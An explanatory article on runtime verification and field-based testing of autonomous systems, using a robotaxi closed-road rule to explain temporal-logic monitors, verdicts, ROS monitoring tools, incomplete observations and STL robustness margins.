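# Runtime Verification and Field-Based Testing of Autonomous Systems

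## Why autonomous systems are still checked after release

An autonomous system is a machine that does a job in the physical world with little or no human control, such as a self-driving car, a delivery drone or a warehouse robot. Its makers test it before release, and much of the checking continues for as long as it is in use. Two families of techniques for this later checking are runtime verification and field-based testing. Runtime verification checks the observed behaviour of a running system against a precisely stated property, such as a rule about where a car may drive. Field-based testing runs tests in the production environment, where the system does its real work, or in-house with data from that environment.

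Runtime verification and field testing were both developed mainly for ordinary software. Runtime verification grew out of model checking, a method for proving that every possible run of a mathematical model obeys a rule. In *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues date the research community that uses that name to a workshop founded in 2001. The literature on field testing is older but small. In *A Survey of Field-based Testing Techniques*, Bertolino, Braione and colleagues found 79 studies published between 1989 and 2017, with substantial activity only from 2002.

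### A robotaxi and a closed road

A robotaxi, a driverless car that carries passengers, must not enter a closed road. Waymo recalled thousands of robotaxis in June 2026 after some broke this rule by driving past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

The *system under test* is whatever the engineers are checking, such as the whole car or only its path-planning software. As the car drives, it passes through states (a position, a speed) and produces events (the camera software detects a sign, the front wheels cross a lane line). A *trace* is the finite, time-ordered record of the states or events observed in one run. A *property* is a rule about behaviour over time, written so that a program can check it. Mathematically, it is the set of traces that obey the rule.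 For the robotaxi, the set contains every trace in which the car is never on a stretch of road while its status is "closed".

A *monitor* is a program that reads a trace and reports whether the property holds. Its output, the *verdict*, is "satisfied", "violated" or "not yet known". If the car rolls past the barrier, the verdict is "violated", and nothing the car does afterwards can change it. After an hour without incident, the verdict is still "not yet known", because the next turn could take the car into a closed street. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, argue for the third value because a monitor with only "true" and "false" would have to call the rule true before a violation and false after it. A monitor for this rule can therefore report a violation, but it cannot report that the rule is satisfied while the journey continues.

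A monitor can check only what a system's *instrumentation* records in the trace. Instrumentation means the changes or additions to a system that make its behaviour visible to a monitor or test. Suppose the status "closed" comes from the car's own cameras. If the camera software misses the sign, the trace shows an open road, and the monitor reports no violation while the car drives through the cones. A data feed from the road authority would expose that mistake, but it would miss a closure that a work crew set up ten minutes ago.

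Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, describe testing as stimulating a system and observing its response. The stimulus can be an explicit input or anything in the surroundings that affects the result. Testing also needs a *test oracle*, which is whatever decides if the observed behaviour is correct. It can be a program, a written specification or a person watching a screen. A monitor can also serve as an oracle. For example, the closed-road monitor can grade simulated drives before release and then run in the released car.

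The last term, *operational design domain*, is used in driving. It means the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. The definition comes from the engineering society SAE, and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) repeats it with a note that the limits can be geographical or depend on the time of day. The ISO vocabulary entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a feature designed only for access-controlled freeways in slow traffic and fair weather, and not for roads under construction. A car with such an exclusion still needs the closed-road rule, because it can fail to notice that the road ahead is outside its domain.

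### Three obstacles before release

Guaranteeing a robot's correct behaviour at design time is impractical or even impossible, according to *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-Based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García et al., 2024), which gives guidelines for robots built on ROS, the most widely used software framework in robotics. This is because the input spaces are large, corner cases are unpredictable, and there is no oracle, meaning a reliable way to decide whether the robot's behaviour is correct.

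A hypothetical example shows the size of the input space. If a road closure can vary in ten respects (type of barrier, wording of the sign, daylight, rain, traffic and so on), with five possibilities for each, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, different closures. At one minute per closure, a single simulator would need more than 18 years to run them all, while ten thousand simulators would finish in under a day. With ten more respects of five possibilities each, the same ten thousand simulators would need about 18,000 years, and this still excludes the movements of other road users over time.

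More computing does not solve the separate problem of unforeseen corner cases, because a simulator can vary only what its builders thought to vary. If none of them imagined a crew blocking a ramp with a parked truck and no sign, none of the ten million simulated closures contains it. Models and simulations also leave out sensor noise, hardware limits and unexpected interactions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes this as a "reality gap" that limits how much confidence design-time results deserve. Caldas and colleagues point out a further difficulty with robots, which change their surroundings by acting in them.

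Testing also requires an oracle, a person or program that decides whether the system behaved correctly in each simulated drive. The closed-road rule is an easy case because it has a yes-or-no answer, but even this rule can be hard to apply. A police officer may wave cars through a closed ramp, or a lone cone may have fallen off a truck. Most driving decisions have no written specification, and Barr and colleagues observe that the human tester is then the final source of judgement, which is slow and expensive. Tools that generate test inputs automatically can therefore produce far more behaviour than anyone can grade.

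### Evidence from ordinary software

In *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017) used public bug reports to try to find out how many of the failures that users meet come from obstacles like these, and how many from careless testing. They looked at five applications: three plugins for the programming environment Eclipse, the office suite OpenOffice, and Nuxeo, a web-based content management system. They inspected 567 reports and kept the 119 that described the failure well enough to analyse, 63 from the Eclipse plugins, 26 from OpenOffice and 30 from Nuxeo.

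Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017) examined each failure for a reason why in-house testing would have had great trouble exposing the fault. If they found one, they called the fault "field-intrinsic"; if not, they attributed it to bad testing. The counts below come from their slides, *Testing In-The-Field*, and the examples come from the paper.

| Why testing missed the fault | Failures | Example |
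|---|---|---|
| Too many combinations to test | 60 | A plugin could not compare a file with a link to a file that had moved |
| Unknown condition in the environment | 15 | A plugin could crash under heavy load because one Java virtual machine reordered its operations, which no document mentioned |
| Unknown condition in the application | 6 | A plugin failed on folders whose names ended in a blank space |
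| Condition impossible to reproduce in-house | 2 | A plugin ignored code that used a Java feature introduced after the plugin's development |
| Bad testing | 36 | A plugin reported a conflict between two identical files |

Of the 119 failures, 83 (70%) came from faults that in-house testing could not realistically have caught. Something outside the program played a part in 78% of those 83, most often a file or other resource, followed by the operating system.

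The 70% is a share of the failures that got past testing, so it does not measure how many faults testing removed. It also depends on judgement. Two of the researchers classified the reports independently and the whole group then settled disagreements, but they often had no specification to consult and had to guess whether a condition was documented. The biggest group, with 60 faults, is the most debatable. A single well-chosen test would have exposed almost any one of them, and the researchers claim only that no practical test campaign would have happened to include that test. Gazzola and colleagues consider 70% an underestimate because they think incomplete bug reports hide some of the conditions that made faults hard to find.

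More important here, the study covered conventional desktop and web software, none of which controlled a vehicle. Only 4 of the 83 failures involved timing, and only 2 involved conditions that a laboratory could not recreate. The researchers expected timing failures to be more common in embedded systems (computers built into machines) and thought failures from irreproducible conditions might be too. That seems right for cars, where braking half a second late can cause a crash. The percentage therefore does not apply to robotaxis, though the reasons behind it probably do, since streets vary in more ways than file systems.

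Of the 83 failures, 44 were silent, meaning the program kept running and a user without special knowledge would have noticed nothing wrong. Field tests can catch such failures only if they include an oracle. *Field Testing of Software Applications* (Gazzola, 2019) reports a later experiment on a different set of 91 real faults that had escaped in-house testing. Tests run in the field could have revealed 32 of them, a useful gain that still leaves about two-thirds undetected.

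### Choosing tests well, or waiting for the facts

Engineers usually respond to the three obstacles by using heuristics to pick a manageable set of tests, or by using information that exists only while the system runs.

The most common heuristic is a coverage criterion, a measure of how much of a program, neural network or scenario space a set of tests has exercised. It gives testers a target and shows them what they have neglected, but it can count only what is already there. The plugin that failed on a trailing blank had no code for that case, so tests could have run every line without exposing the fault. Such gaps seem to be common. *An industrial study on the differences between pre-release and post-release bugs* examined 37 software projects at the bank BGL BNP Paribas and found that fixing about 82% of the post-release bugs involved adding code.

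Runtime monitoring reduces the need to predict operating conditions before release. Engineers don't have to predict next Tuesday's road closures if a monitor can observe the car encountering them. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) recommends this approach above all for systems that outsiders can observe only in part or whose internals they cannot inspect, because only observation can resolve the uncertainty in those cases. Monitoring can also support a proof. Engineers might prove that the route planner never chooses a closed road, assuming that closure data reaches the car within thirty seconds. The proof holds only if that assumption is true, which a monitor can check on every trip.

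Monitoring is also mathematically a smaller task than model checking. Let ⟦φ⟧ be the set of traces that satisfy a property φ, and let L(M) be the set of all runs of a model M. Model checking has to show that every run is in ⟦φ⟧, so that L(M) ⊆ ⟦φ⟧. A monitor only has to check whether a single trace w is in ⟦φ⟧. Leucker and Schallhart note that this second problem often has lower computational complexity, and it requires no model of the car. However, the result covers only the observed run, so a thousand trips without a violation do not prove that the next trip will satisfy φ.

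In testing, a tester chooses the inputs, such as a closed ramp at night in the rain, and observes what the car does. Runtime verification checks only the situations that arise in operation, which is why Leucker and Schallhart call it a form of passive testing. If the city closes no roads this month, monitoring provides no evidence about how the car handles closures, however many miles it drives. Leucker and Schallhart also suggest that leaving a monitor in the finished product amounts to "testing forever" and is in a certain sense complete. It is complete only in the sense that every run gets checked, and the monitor reports a violation only once the car is already on the closed road.

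The terms "online" and "offline" cause confusion because they mean different things in runtime verification and field-based testing. A monitor is online if it works during the run and offline if it works afterwards on a recorded trace. An online monitor might still stop the car, while an offline one has no deadline and can go back and forth through the whole record. Bertolino and colleagues instead call a field test online if it exercises the operational system, and offline if it exercises a separate copy in the same production environment. The two meanings are independent, so an offline field test can use an online monitor. For example, engineers could run a second copy of the driving software in a robotaxi, feed it an invented road closure, and have a monitor judge its planned route during the run.

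## How a monitor checks a rule while the system runs

A program cannot check the closed-road rule, "the car must never enter a closed road", while it is written in English. Engineers first rewrite it as a formula with only one possible reading. They then build a small state machine from the formula and feed it the car's data one event at a time.

### The rule as a formula

The usual language for such formulas is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 181 papers that apply mathematical specification and verification to robots. Of these, 90 stated properties in temporal logic, far more than used any other notation. Only 24 used runtime verification, while 130 used model checking. These counts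 cover published research, so they do not show what robot makers run on their machines.

An LTL formula is built from propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step of a trace. The closed-road rule uses two. The proposition *closed* is true when the road directly ahead of the car is closed, and *enter* is true when the car moves into that road. An event is the set of propositions that are true at one step, so there are four possible events: {}, {closed}, {enter} and {closed, enter}.

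The temporal operators are:

- G p, "always p": p is true now and at every later step.
- F p, "eventually p": p is true now or at some later step.
- X p, "next p": p is true at the next step.
- p U q, "p until q": q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.

Only "until" needs a careful definition. Let σ be an infinite trace and σⁱ the part of it from step i onwards. Then σ satisfies p U q if there is a step i ≥ 0 such that σⁱ satisfies q, and σʲ satisfies p for every j with 0 ≤ j < i. "Eventually q" is short for "true U q", and "always p" is short for "not eventually not p".

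In LTL the closed-road rule is

G(closed → ¬enter)

or "at every step, if the road ahead is closed, the car does not enter it". The part in brackets is false only when *closed* and *enter* are true together, so a single event, {closed, enter}, breaks the rule for the whole trace.

A formula can easily be stricter than its author meant. "The doors stay locked until the car has parked" seems to translate to *locked* U *parked*, but that formula is false if the car never parks, even if the doors stay locked throughout. If only the doors matter, the author needs the weaker formula (*locked* U *parked*) ∨ G *locked*.

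### Getting the data to the monitor

In the robotics framework ROS, a robot's software consists of separate processes called nodes, such as one for the camera and one for planning the route. Nodes exchange messages over named channels called topics. A node publishes messages on a topic, and any number of other nodes can subscribe to it.

Logging is the least intrusive way to collect events. Caldas and colleagues distinguish inline logging, where developers insert recording statements into a node's source code, from outline logging, where a separate program records data from outside the node. Outline logging doesn't require access to the source code, but it can't record data that a node never sends. Too much logging can slow the robot down, while too little gives testers an incomplete record and can cause false alarms.

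A good recording tool adds very little delay. *Message Flow Analysis with Complex Causal Links for Distributed ROS 2 Systems* (2022) reports an average delay of 0.0033 milliseconds per message for the tool ros2_tracing. The robot software in that study passes data through three to eight messages, which takes 240 to 370 milliseconds. Recording eight messages would add less than 0.03 milliseconds. Engineers can reduce the load further by tracing only some processes, as *ros2_tracing* (2022) notes.

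To stop a dangerous command from arriving, a monitor has to sit between the nodes as a proxy, because a monitor that only listens does not affect the flow of messages. *ROSRV* (Huang, Erdogan and colleagues, 2014) describes an early system of this kind. In the original version of ROS, a publishing node registers its address with a central program, the Master. A subscriber asks the Master for the address and then connects directly to the publisher. ROSRV puts another program in front of the Master, and this program gives subscribers the address of a monitor instead. Every message then passes through the monitor, which can forward, change or drop it. Neither ROS nor the robot's own code needs to change.

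Huang and colleagues tried ROSRV on the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle with a paintball gun. Nothing in the robot's software stopped it from shooting itself, so they added a monitor that reads the gun's angle and drops the trigger message whenever the gun points at the robot. With more than ten nodes running, monitoring delayed messages by a few milliseconds. That was acceptable for the LandShark, but they expected monitoring to scale poorly to robots with many more nodes, because all the monitors share one process.

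ROSRV was also hard to keep up to date. *ROSMonitoring* (Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 ROSRV's latest version worked only with a release of ROS whose support had ended in 2014. The tool presented in that paper uses a simpler method and renames channels. Suppose a node publishes on the topic "chatter". An engineer lists that topic in a configuration file, and a script changes the node's settings so that it publishes on "chatter_mon" instead. The monitor reads from "chatter_mon" and republishes acceptable messages on "chatter", where the subscriber still listens. If the engineer leaves out the renaming, the monitor only listens, which is useful for proprietary software that outsiders may not alter.

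ROSMonitoring also separates the program that intercepts messages from the program that checks them, so engineers can switch to another property language without redoing the instrumentation. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024) extended the tool from topics to services, in which one node sends a request and another replies. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) added actions, which are longer jobs such as driving to a given point. ROS 2, the current generation of ROS, spreads each action over two topics and three services, so the monitor has to use the job's identification number to group its messages.

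A monitor acting as a proxy must also follow the channel's protocol. If it discards a request to start an action, the node that sent the request waits for an answer that never comes, so the monitor sends back a refusal instead. To stop an action that has already started, the monitor has to send a cancel request, because blocking the progress reports would only hide the action.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured the delay from monitoring across 7,600 combinations of settings, using short computing jobs and no robot. The median run took 6.5 times as long with monitoring as without. The jobs finished almost instantly, so the fixed overhead of checking made up most of the run time, and the absolute delays are more useful than the ratio for judging the effect on a robot. With a single pair of nodes, monitoring added roughly 5 to 8 milliseconds per action. Across all the settings, the median added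 delay rose to 16.8 milliseconds for the jobs with the most data. A city car at 15 metres per second travels 12 centimetres in 8 milliseconds. The judging program in this benchmark approved everything without evaluating a rule, so a real rule would add to the delay.

Whether such a delay matters depends on how much slack the robot has. Caldas and colleagues advise teams to compare the robot's normal performance with the performance it needs before choosing a monitoring method. If a planner must answer within 100 milliseconds and normally takes 80, all the monitoring on that path has to fit into the remaining 20. If it normally takes 99, there is almost no room for a proxy, and logging may be the only option.

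### From messages to propositions

Someone has to write code that computes the propositions *closed* and *enter* from positions, maps and sign detections, because no ROS message contains them directly. The monitor's verdict can be no more reliable than that code.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando illustrate this with a simulated robot that has wheels and an arm. One of their rules, G(arm_request → ¬navigation_active), has the same form as the closed-road rule and forbids new arm movements while the robot is driving. The proposition *arm_request* corresponds to one kind of message, but *navigation_active* has to be tracked over time. The code sets it to true when the navigation software accepts a destination and back to false when that software reports that the drive has ended. In a scripted test, the robot received a request to move its arm during a five-metre drive. The arm moved when there was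 no monitor, but when the monitor was running, it refused the request and the robot kept driving. This single simulated test shows that the mechanism works, but not how reliable it would be over months of use.

The code must also keep track of which object an event concerns. Suppose a robotaxi receives a report at 9:00 that Oak Street is closed, and turns into Elm Street at 9:05. If the code drops the street names, *closed* is still true at 9:05 and the monitor reports a violation for a legal turn. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (Shen, Yaseen and colleagues, 2025) describes PyMOP, a tool that handles the same problem in ordinary software, where events on one file must not affect the check of a rule about another. PyMOP splits the trace into a slice for each object and runs a copy of the monitor on each slice. To save memory, it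 can delay creating a copy until an event makes a violation possible. For the robotaxi, that event would be a closure report, so open streets would need no monitor.

Where the data come from also determines how early the monitor can act, even when the formula is the same. If *enter* means that the car's position has crossed the line, the monitor reports the violation after it has happened. If *enter* means that the planner has sent a command to turn into the road, a proxy can hold the command back.

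### Three verdicts

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, but a monitor has only ever seen a finite one. The standard solution is to consider every way in which the trace could go on. Leucker (2025), in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, gives the definition. Let u be the finite trace so far and φ the property. The verdict on u is:

- satisfied, if uσ satisfies φ for every infinite continuation σ;
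- violated, if uσ satisfies φ for no infinite continuation σ;
- not yet known, in all other cases.

"Every continuation" includes physically impossible ones, such as a car entering a road in another city one second from now. The monitor cannot exclude them because classical runtime verification, as Bollig explains, treats the system as one that could do anything. A monitor with a good model of the system could sometimes reach a verdict sooner.

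### Building the monitor

A monitor cannot check infinitely many futures during a drive, so the construction that Leucker describes accounts for them in advance. For the closed-road rule, this construction is short enough to follow by hand.

1. **Two automata.** An automaton is a set of states with arrows between them, and each arrow carries an event. A Büchi automaton reads infinite traces and accepts a trace if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. The automaton for the rule has two states, *fine* and *broken*. It starts in *fine*, which is accepting, and stays there until the event {closed, enter} moves it to *broken*, which it can never leave. The automaton for the negation, "eventually the car enters a closed road", has the states *searching* and *found*. It starts in *searching* and may stay there on any event, but on {closed, enter} it may also move to *found*. It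 then stays in *found*, its accepting state.

2. **An emptiness check for each state.** For every state, the construction tests whether the automaton could accept any infinite trace at all if it started there. From *fine* it could, for example if the car never meets a closure again. From *broken* it could not. Both *searching* and *found* pass the test.

3. **Automata for finite traces.** The states that passed the check become the accepting states. The rule automaton now accepts exactly the finite traces after which the rule can still hold, and the negation automaton accepts those after which the rule can still fail.

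4. **Determinization.** On {closed, enter}, the negation automaton has a choice between staying in *searching* and moving to *found*. A monitor must always know where it is, so the construction replaces single states with sets of states. The automaton starts in {searching} and moves to {searching, found} on that event. The rule automaton has no such choices and stays as it is.

5. **The product machine.** The two automata run side by side as one machine, whose states are pairs. The verdict is "violated" if the rule automaton is in a non-accepting state, "satisfied" if the negation automaton is in a non-accepting state, and "not yet known" if both are in accepting states.

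For the closed-road rule, the product machine can reach only two pairs. It starts in *fine* with {searching}, where the verdict is "not yet known". The event {closed, enter} takes it to *broken* with {searching, found}, where the verdict is "violated". The verdict is therefore never "satisfied".

Other formulas can produce far larger machines. The Büchi automaton can grow exponentially with the formula's length n, and determinization can add a second exponential, so the worst-case size is on the order of 2^(2ⁿ) states. The closed-road formula has five symbols and needs only two states, but the bound, taken literally, would allow 2³² states, or about 4.3 billion. Leucker's construction ends by minimizing the machine, so no smaller one gives the same verdicts. The machine is built before the car leaves the depot. On the road, the monitor only looks up its next state in a table and does not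 have to store the trace.

### A short drive

Here is the two-state monitor on a drive of six events.

| Step | What the car does | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drives along an open road | {} | Not yet known |
| 2 | Turns into an open side street | {enter} | Not yet known |
| 3 | Comes up to a closed ramp | {closed} | Not yet known |
| 4 | Drives past the ramp | {} | Not yet known |
| 5 | Enters a second closed ramp | {closed, enter} | Violated |
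| 6 | Backs out again | {} | Violated |

At step 4 the car has just behaved correctly at a closure, but the verdict has not changed. The verdict is "satisfied" only if every continuation of the trace satisfies the rule. Any trace without a violation, however long, can be followed by the event {closed, enter}, which breaks the rule, so the verdict can never be "satisfied".

An engineer can still confirm from the log of a finished trip that the car entered no closed road, which is often what a safety team wants to know.

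### Rules that never get a verdict

For some rules, a monitor can report neither satisfaction nor violation, whatever happens. Researchers call a property φ *monitorable* if, for every finite trace u, some finite continuation v makes the verdict on uv "satisfied" or "violated". This requires only that a verdict remain possible, so the closed-road rule is monitorable even though the monitor will never reach a verdict on a car that always obeys it.

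Driving versions of some standard formulas show the differences:

| Rule | Formula | Can a monitor report a violation? | Can it report satisfaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car never enters a closed road | G(closed → ¬enter) | Yes | No |
| The car eventually arrives | F arrived | No | Yes |
| The doors stay locked until the car parks, and it does park | locked U parked | Yes | Yes |
| Every stop is eventually followed by movement | G(stopped → F moving) | No | No |

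The rule about stops is not monitorable, because no finite trace can show that it holds or that it fails. A robotaxi that has blocked a junction for three hours could still satisfy the rule by driving off in the next minute and moving on after every later stop. One that has moved on promptly after every stop so far could still break the rule if it stops in the next minute and stays there for good. Pinisetty, Antignac and colleagues make the same point in *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) about the rule "every request is acknowledged", a common kind of software requirement.

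A deadline lets the monitor detect violations. Suppose the rule is "after every stop, the car moves again within 60 seconds", and the monitor receives one event per second. If the car has not moved in any of the 60 events after a stop, no later event can undo the violation, and the verdict is "violated". Any trace that breaks this rule does so after a finite time, which is how Bollig defines safety properties, and all safety properties are monitorable. The monitor still cannot confirm the rule for good, because the car could always get stuck later.

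The original sentence did not include a deadline, so somebody has to choose the 60 seconds. A car that correctly waits two minutes for a freight train would then break the rule. The monitor also needs a signal that time has passed even when the robot sends nothing, because otherwise a frozen computer would look the same as no event. The monitor therefore depends on an accurate clock, which is harder to guarantee when several computers each keep their own time.

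### Where the rules come from

Traffic law is an obvious source of rules for a robotaxi. But lawmakers write it for human drivers, who use judgement to fill in the gaps, so anyone formalizing the law has to fill them in explicitly.

Take the duty to keep a safe distance from the car in front. As a formula it is just G(gap ≥ safe), and all the difficulty lies in the word "safe". One reasonable definition is the distance that lets the car behind stop without a collision if the car in front brakes hard:

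safe = v·r + v²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, r is the reaction time of the rear car, and b and c are the rates at which the rear and front cars can brake. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), both brake at 8 metres per second squared and the reaction time is half a second, the safe distance is 15 metres. If the rear car manages only 6 metres per second squared, perhaps because it is carrying a heavy load, the distance is almost 34 metres. The phrase "a safe distance" does not specify which figure to use, so the programmer has to pick one, and the monitor will enforce it as though it were the law. The monitor will also give the same verdict for a gap one centimetre too short as for one 20 metres too short, which is one reason some monitors compute a numerical margin instead.

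Exceptions also make a rule harder to monitor. To allow for a police officer who waves cars through, the rule should perhaps be G((closed ∧ ¬waved_through) → ¬enter). This version doesn't flag a car for obeying the officer, but the software now has to recognize the officer's gesture. If it mistakes a pedestrian's wave for permission, the monitor will miss a real violation. A road that is "closed except for access" adds another condition, which depends on the passenger's destination and is not visible on the street.

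Engineers also find limits by trial and error. In a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity, Ferrando and colleagues blocked commands to turn at a speed above 10 or to drive straight at a speed above 15. They describe these numbers as arbitrary and chose them by testing what kept the rover from rolling over. This is a sensible way to start, but the limits may not prevent rollovers on terrain that differs from the simulator's.

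Some tools help with the translation into logic. *Monitoring ROS2* describes a chain of programs that turns written requirements into monitors. Engineers write the requirements in a restricted form of English with a fixed meaning. The first program translates these into temporal logic, and others turn the formulas into monitors that run as ROS 2 nodes. This removes much of the error-prone manual work, which matters because a mistake in a monitor can endanger a mission. It does not help when a requirement is clear but wrong. Azaiez and colleagues cite earlier work that lists requirements and specifications among the grand challenges in verifying autonomous systems.

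### Missing rules and wrong rules

A monitor detects only violations of the rules it has been given. The LandShark could also tip over if it accelerated too quickly, and the monitor that kept it from shooting itself would not have detected this. Somebody had to think of each hazard separately. When a monitor reports no violations, the robot may be behaving well, or nobody may have written the relevant rule.

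A wrong rule is hard to spot because its verdicts look like any others. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, use the example of a rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. To check whether the rover finds a cut in a barrel and gives a warning, they use the formula F(cut ∧ X warning). This formula is true as soon as the rover has warned about one cut, and the verdict then stays "satisfied" even if the rover ignores every later cut. It is true on one of their example traces, in which a cut is present at three steps in a row and the rover gives a warning only after the last. If the aim is a warning for every cut, the formula should be G(cut → X warning), which the same trace violates.

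Ordinary software provides some evidence of how often people disagree with a rule. Shen and colleagues checked 73 rules on the correct use of Python and its libraries while running the tests of 1,463 open-source projects. They found what they considered 121 bugs and reported 93 of them to the developers, who confirmed or fixed 44 and rejected 12. The developers therefore rejected about a fifth of the reports they had decided on. A rejection does not prove that the rule was wrong, as a developer may think the violation is harmless. But these rules came from a field with written documentation. Rules about good driving have less documentation to draw on, so people probably don't agree on them more often.

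### When the monitor cannot see everything

A monitor can give the wrong verdict on a correct rule if some of the data are missing. A standard LTL monitor treats any proposition that is absent from an event as false. This is harmless if the monitor has complete information, but on a robot a proposition may be absent because a sensor failed or could not tell two things apart.

The barrel rover shows what can go wrong. Ferrando and Malvone give one trace of what really happened and another that lacks the data on radiation and cuts:

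| Step | What really happened | What reached the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rover at barrel 1, gamma radiation, cut | Rover at barrel 1 |
| 2 | Rover at barrel 2, gamma radiation, cut, rover turns back to base | Rover at barrel 2, rover turns back to base |
| 3 | Cut | Nothing |
| 4 | Warning | Warning |

One rule says the rover must not turn back to base unless there is gamma radiation. The rover follows this rule at step 2 because there is radiation, but the standard monitor has no record of it, treats it as absent and wrongly reports a violation. Another rule is that gamma radiation must never occur at a barrel. Step 1 breaks this rule, but the monitor misses the violation because of the same gap in the data, and its verdict remains "not yet known".

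Ferrando and Malvone address this by recording truth and falsehood separately. Each proposition p becomes two, "p is true" and "p is false", and if neither appears in an event, the value of p is unknown. Engineers also list the propositions that the sensors may confuse. If the rover cannot distinguish alpha, beta and gamma radiation, the monitor groups them and records the group as true only if all three are present and as false only if all three are absent. At step 2 only gamma radiation is present, so the monitor records nothing about radiation and raises no false alarm.

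This requires more verdicts. The monitor can report that the property is undefined, meaning that no future data could show whether it holds. It can also report that the property is unknown but can no longer turn out to be satisfied, or unknown but can no longer turn out to be violated. After step 2, the rule about turning back is "unknown, but never satisfied". Because that step was unclear, the monitor can no longer confirm that the rule was always followed, but it could still detect a clear violation later.

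Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever their monitor reports "satisfied" or "violated", a monitor with full information would report the same. However, their monitor reaches a definite verdict less often. The proof assumes that the list of things the sensors confuse is complete. If a robotaxi's camera software cannot tell whether a sign closes the whole road or just one lane, and engineers have listed the two as confusable, the monitor will treat the closure as unknown. The method does not help if the software misses the sign.

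Later observations can sometimes make up for missing ones. Bollig treats this as a problem of diagnosis, which means detecting a fault that is not directly visible. A fault is diagnosable if, whenever it occurs, the observer can eventually be certain that it did. If the road authority's data feed always lists a closure eventually, the monitor can establish that the car broke the rule, though too late to prevent it. If the feed has no deadline for listing closures, this can take arbitrarily long. If a drive onto a closed road produces exactly the same observations as a drive onto an open one, no monitor can tell the two apart, whatever formula it uses.

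## Measuring the margin of safety and predicting violations

A monitor that reports only whether a rule is satisfied or violated gives no warning as the gap to the car in front shrinks toward the minimum allowed. Engineers can use the same trace to compute how close the system is to violating the rule and to forecast whether it will.

### Rules about quantities

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, extends linear temporal logic to signals, which are quantities such as speed or distance that have a numerical value at each moment. Its basic statements compare a signal with a threshold, as in "speed ≤ 30", and its temporal operators can have time limits. G[0,10] p means p is true throughout the next 10 seconds, and F[0,10] p means p is true at some moment in the next 10 seconds. A monitor can decide either formula within 10 seconds.

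STL also comes with a numerical score called *robustness*, written ρ, which measures how far a trace is from breaking a property, or how badly it has broken it. A positive value means that the trace satisfies the property and a negative value means that it violates it. A value of exactly zero does not settle the matter. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, which presents a monitoring tool of that name, list the standard formulas. They start from the thresholds and work outwards:

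| Property | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x(t) − c |
| x ≤ c | c − x(t) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, s) for s from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, s) for s from t + a to t + b |

The safety margin of an "and" is the minimum of its parts' margins, because every part must hold. The margin of an "or" is the maximum, because only one part must hold. "Always" acts as an "and" over time, so it takes the minimum margin over that period, and "eventually" acts as an "or" over time, so it takes the maximum.

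### A following distance over five steps

The rule G[0,4](gap − safe ≥ 0) requires a car to keep a safe distance for the next four seconds. The safe distance comes from the earlier braking formula, again with a reaction time of half a second and both cars braking at 8 metres per second squared. In this invented trace, with one reading per second, the front car slows down and the rear car reacts late.

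| Time (s) | Rear speed (m/s) | Front speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Safe distance (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30.00 | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| 1 | 30 | 28 | 29.00 | 22.25 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 29 | 26 | 26.50 | 24.81 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 26 | 26 | 25.00 | 13.00 | 12.00 |
| 4 | 25 | 26 | 25.50 | 9.31 | 16.19 |

The robustness of the rule is the smallest margin, 1.69 metres, which occurs at second 2. The cars are closest together at second 3, but the margin is smaller at second 2 because the rear car is still going 3 metres per second faster than the car in front. For an "eventually" rule, such as "at some point in these four seconds the car has at least 10 metres to spare", the robustness is the largest margin minus 10 metres, or 6.19 metres.

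Robustness also shows how much measurement error the verdict can tolerate. If every margin in the table is wrong by less than 1.69 metres, the rule still holds. The margin depends on the speeds as well as the distance, so a radar that measures distance well may not be enough. If the front car was actually travelling at 25.4 metres per second at second 2, rather than the measured 26, the safe distance was 26.74 metres and the following car broke the rule.

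These formulas measure the margin in the signal's own units, not how close the car came to missing a deadline. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) mentions other versions of robustness that measure time, such as how long before its deadline a required event occurs. An engineer would probably prefer a time-based measure for the rule that a robotaxi must move again within 60 seconds of stopping.

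### How units change the answer

The minimum and maximum compare numbers regardless of what they measure, so the choice of units can change which requirement looks closest to failure. Suppose the monitor also checks a speed limit of 110 km/h (30.56 metres per second) on the same trace, where the rear car's top speed was 108 km/h (30 metres per second). In metres per second, the speed limit has a margin of 0.56 and the following distance has a margin of 1.69, so the combined robustness is 0.56 and the speed limit looks closest to failure. In km/h, the speed margin is 2, so the combined robustness is 1.69 and the following distance looks closest. The verdict is the same in both cases because changing units cannot turn a positive margin into a negative one.

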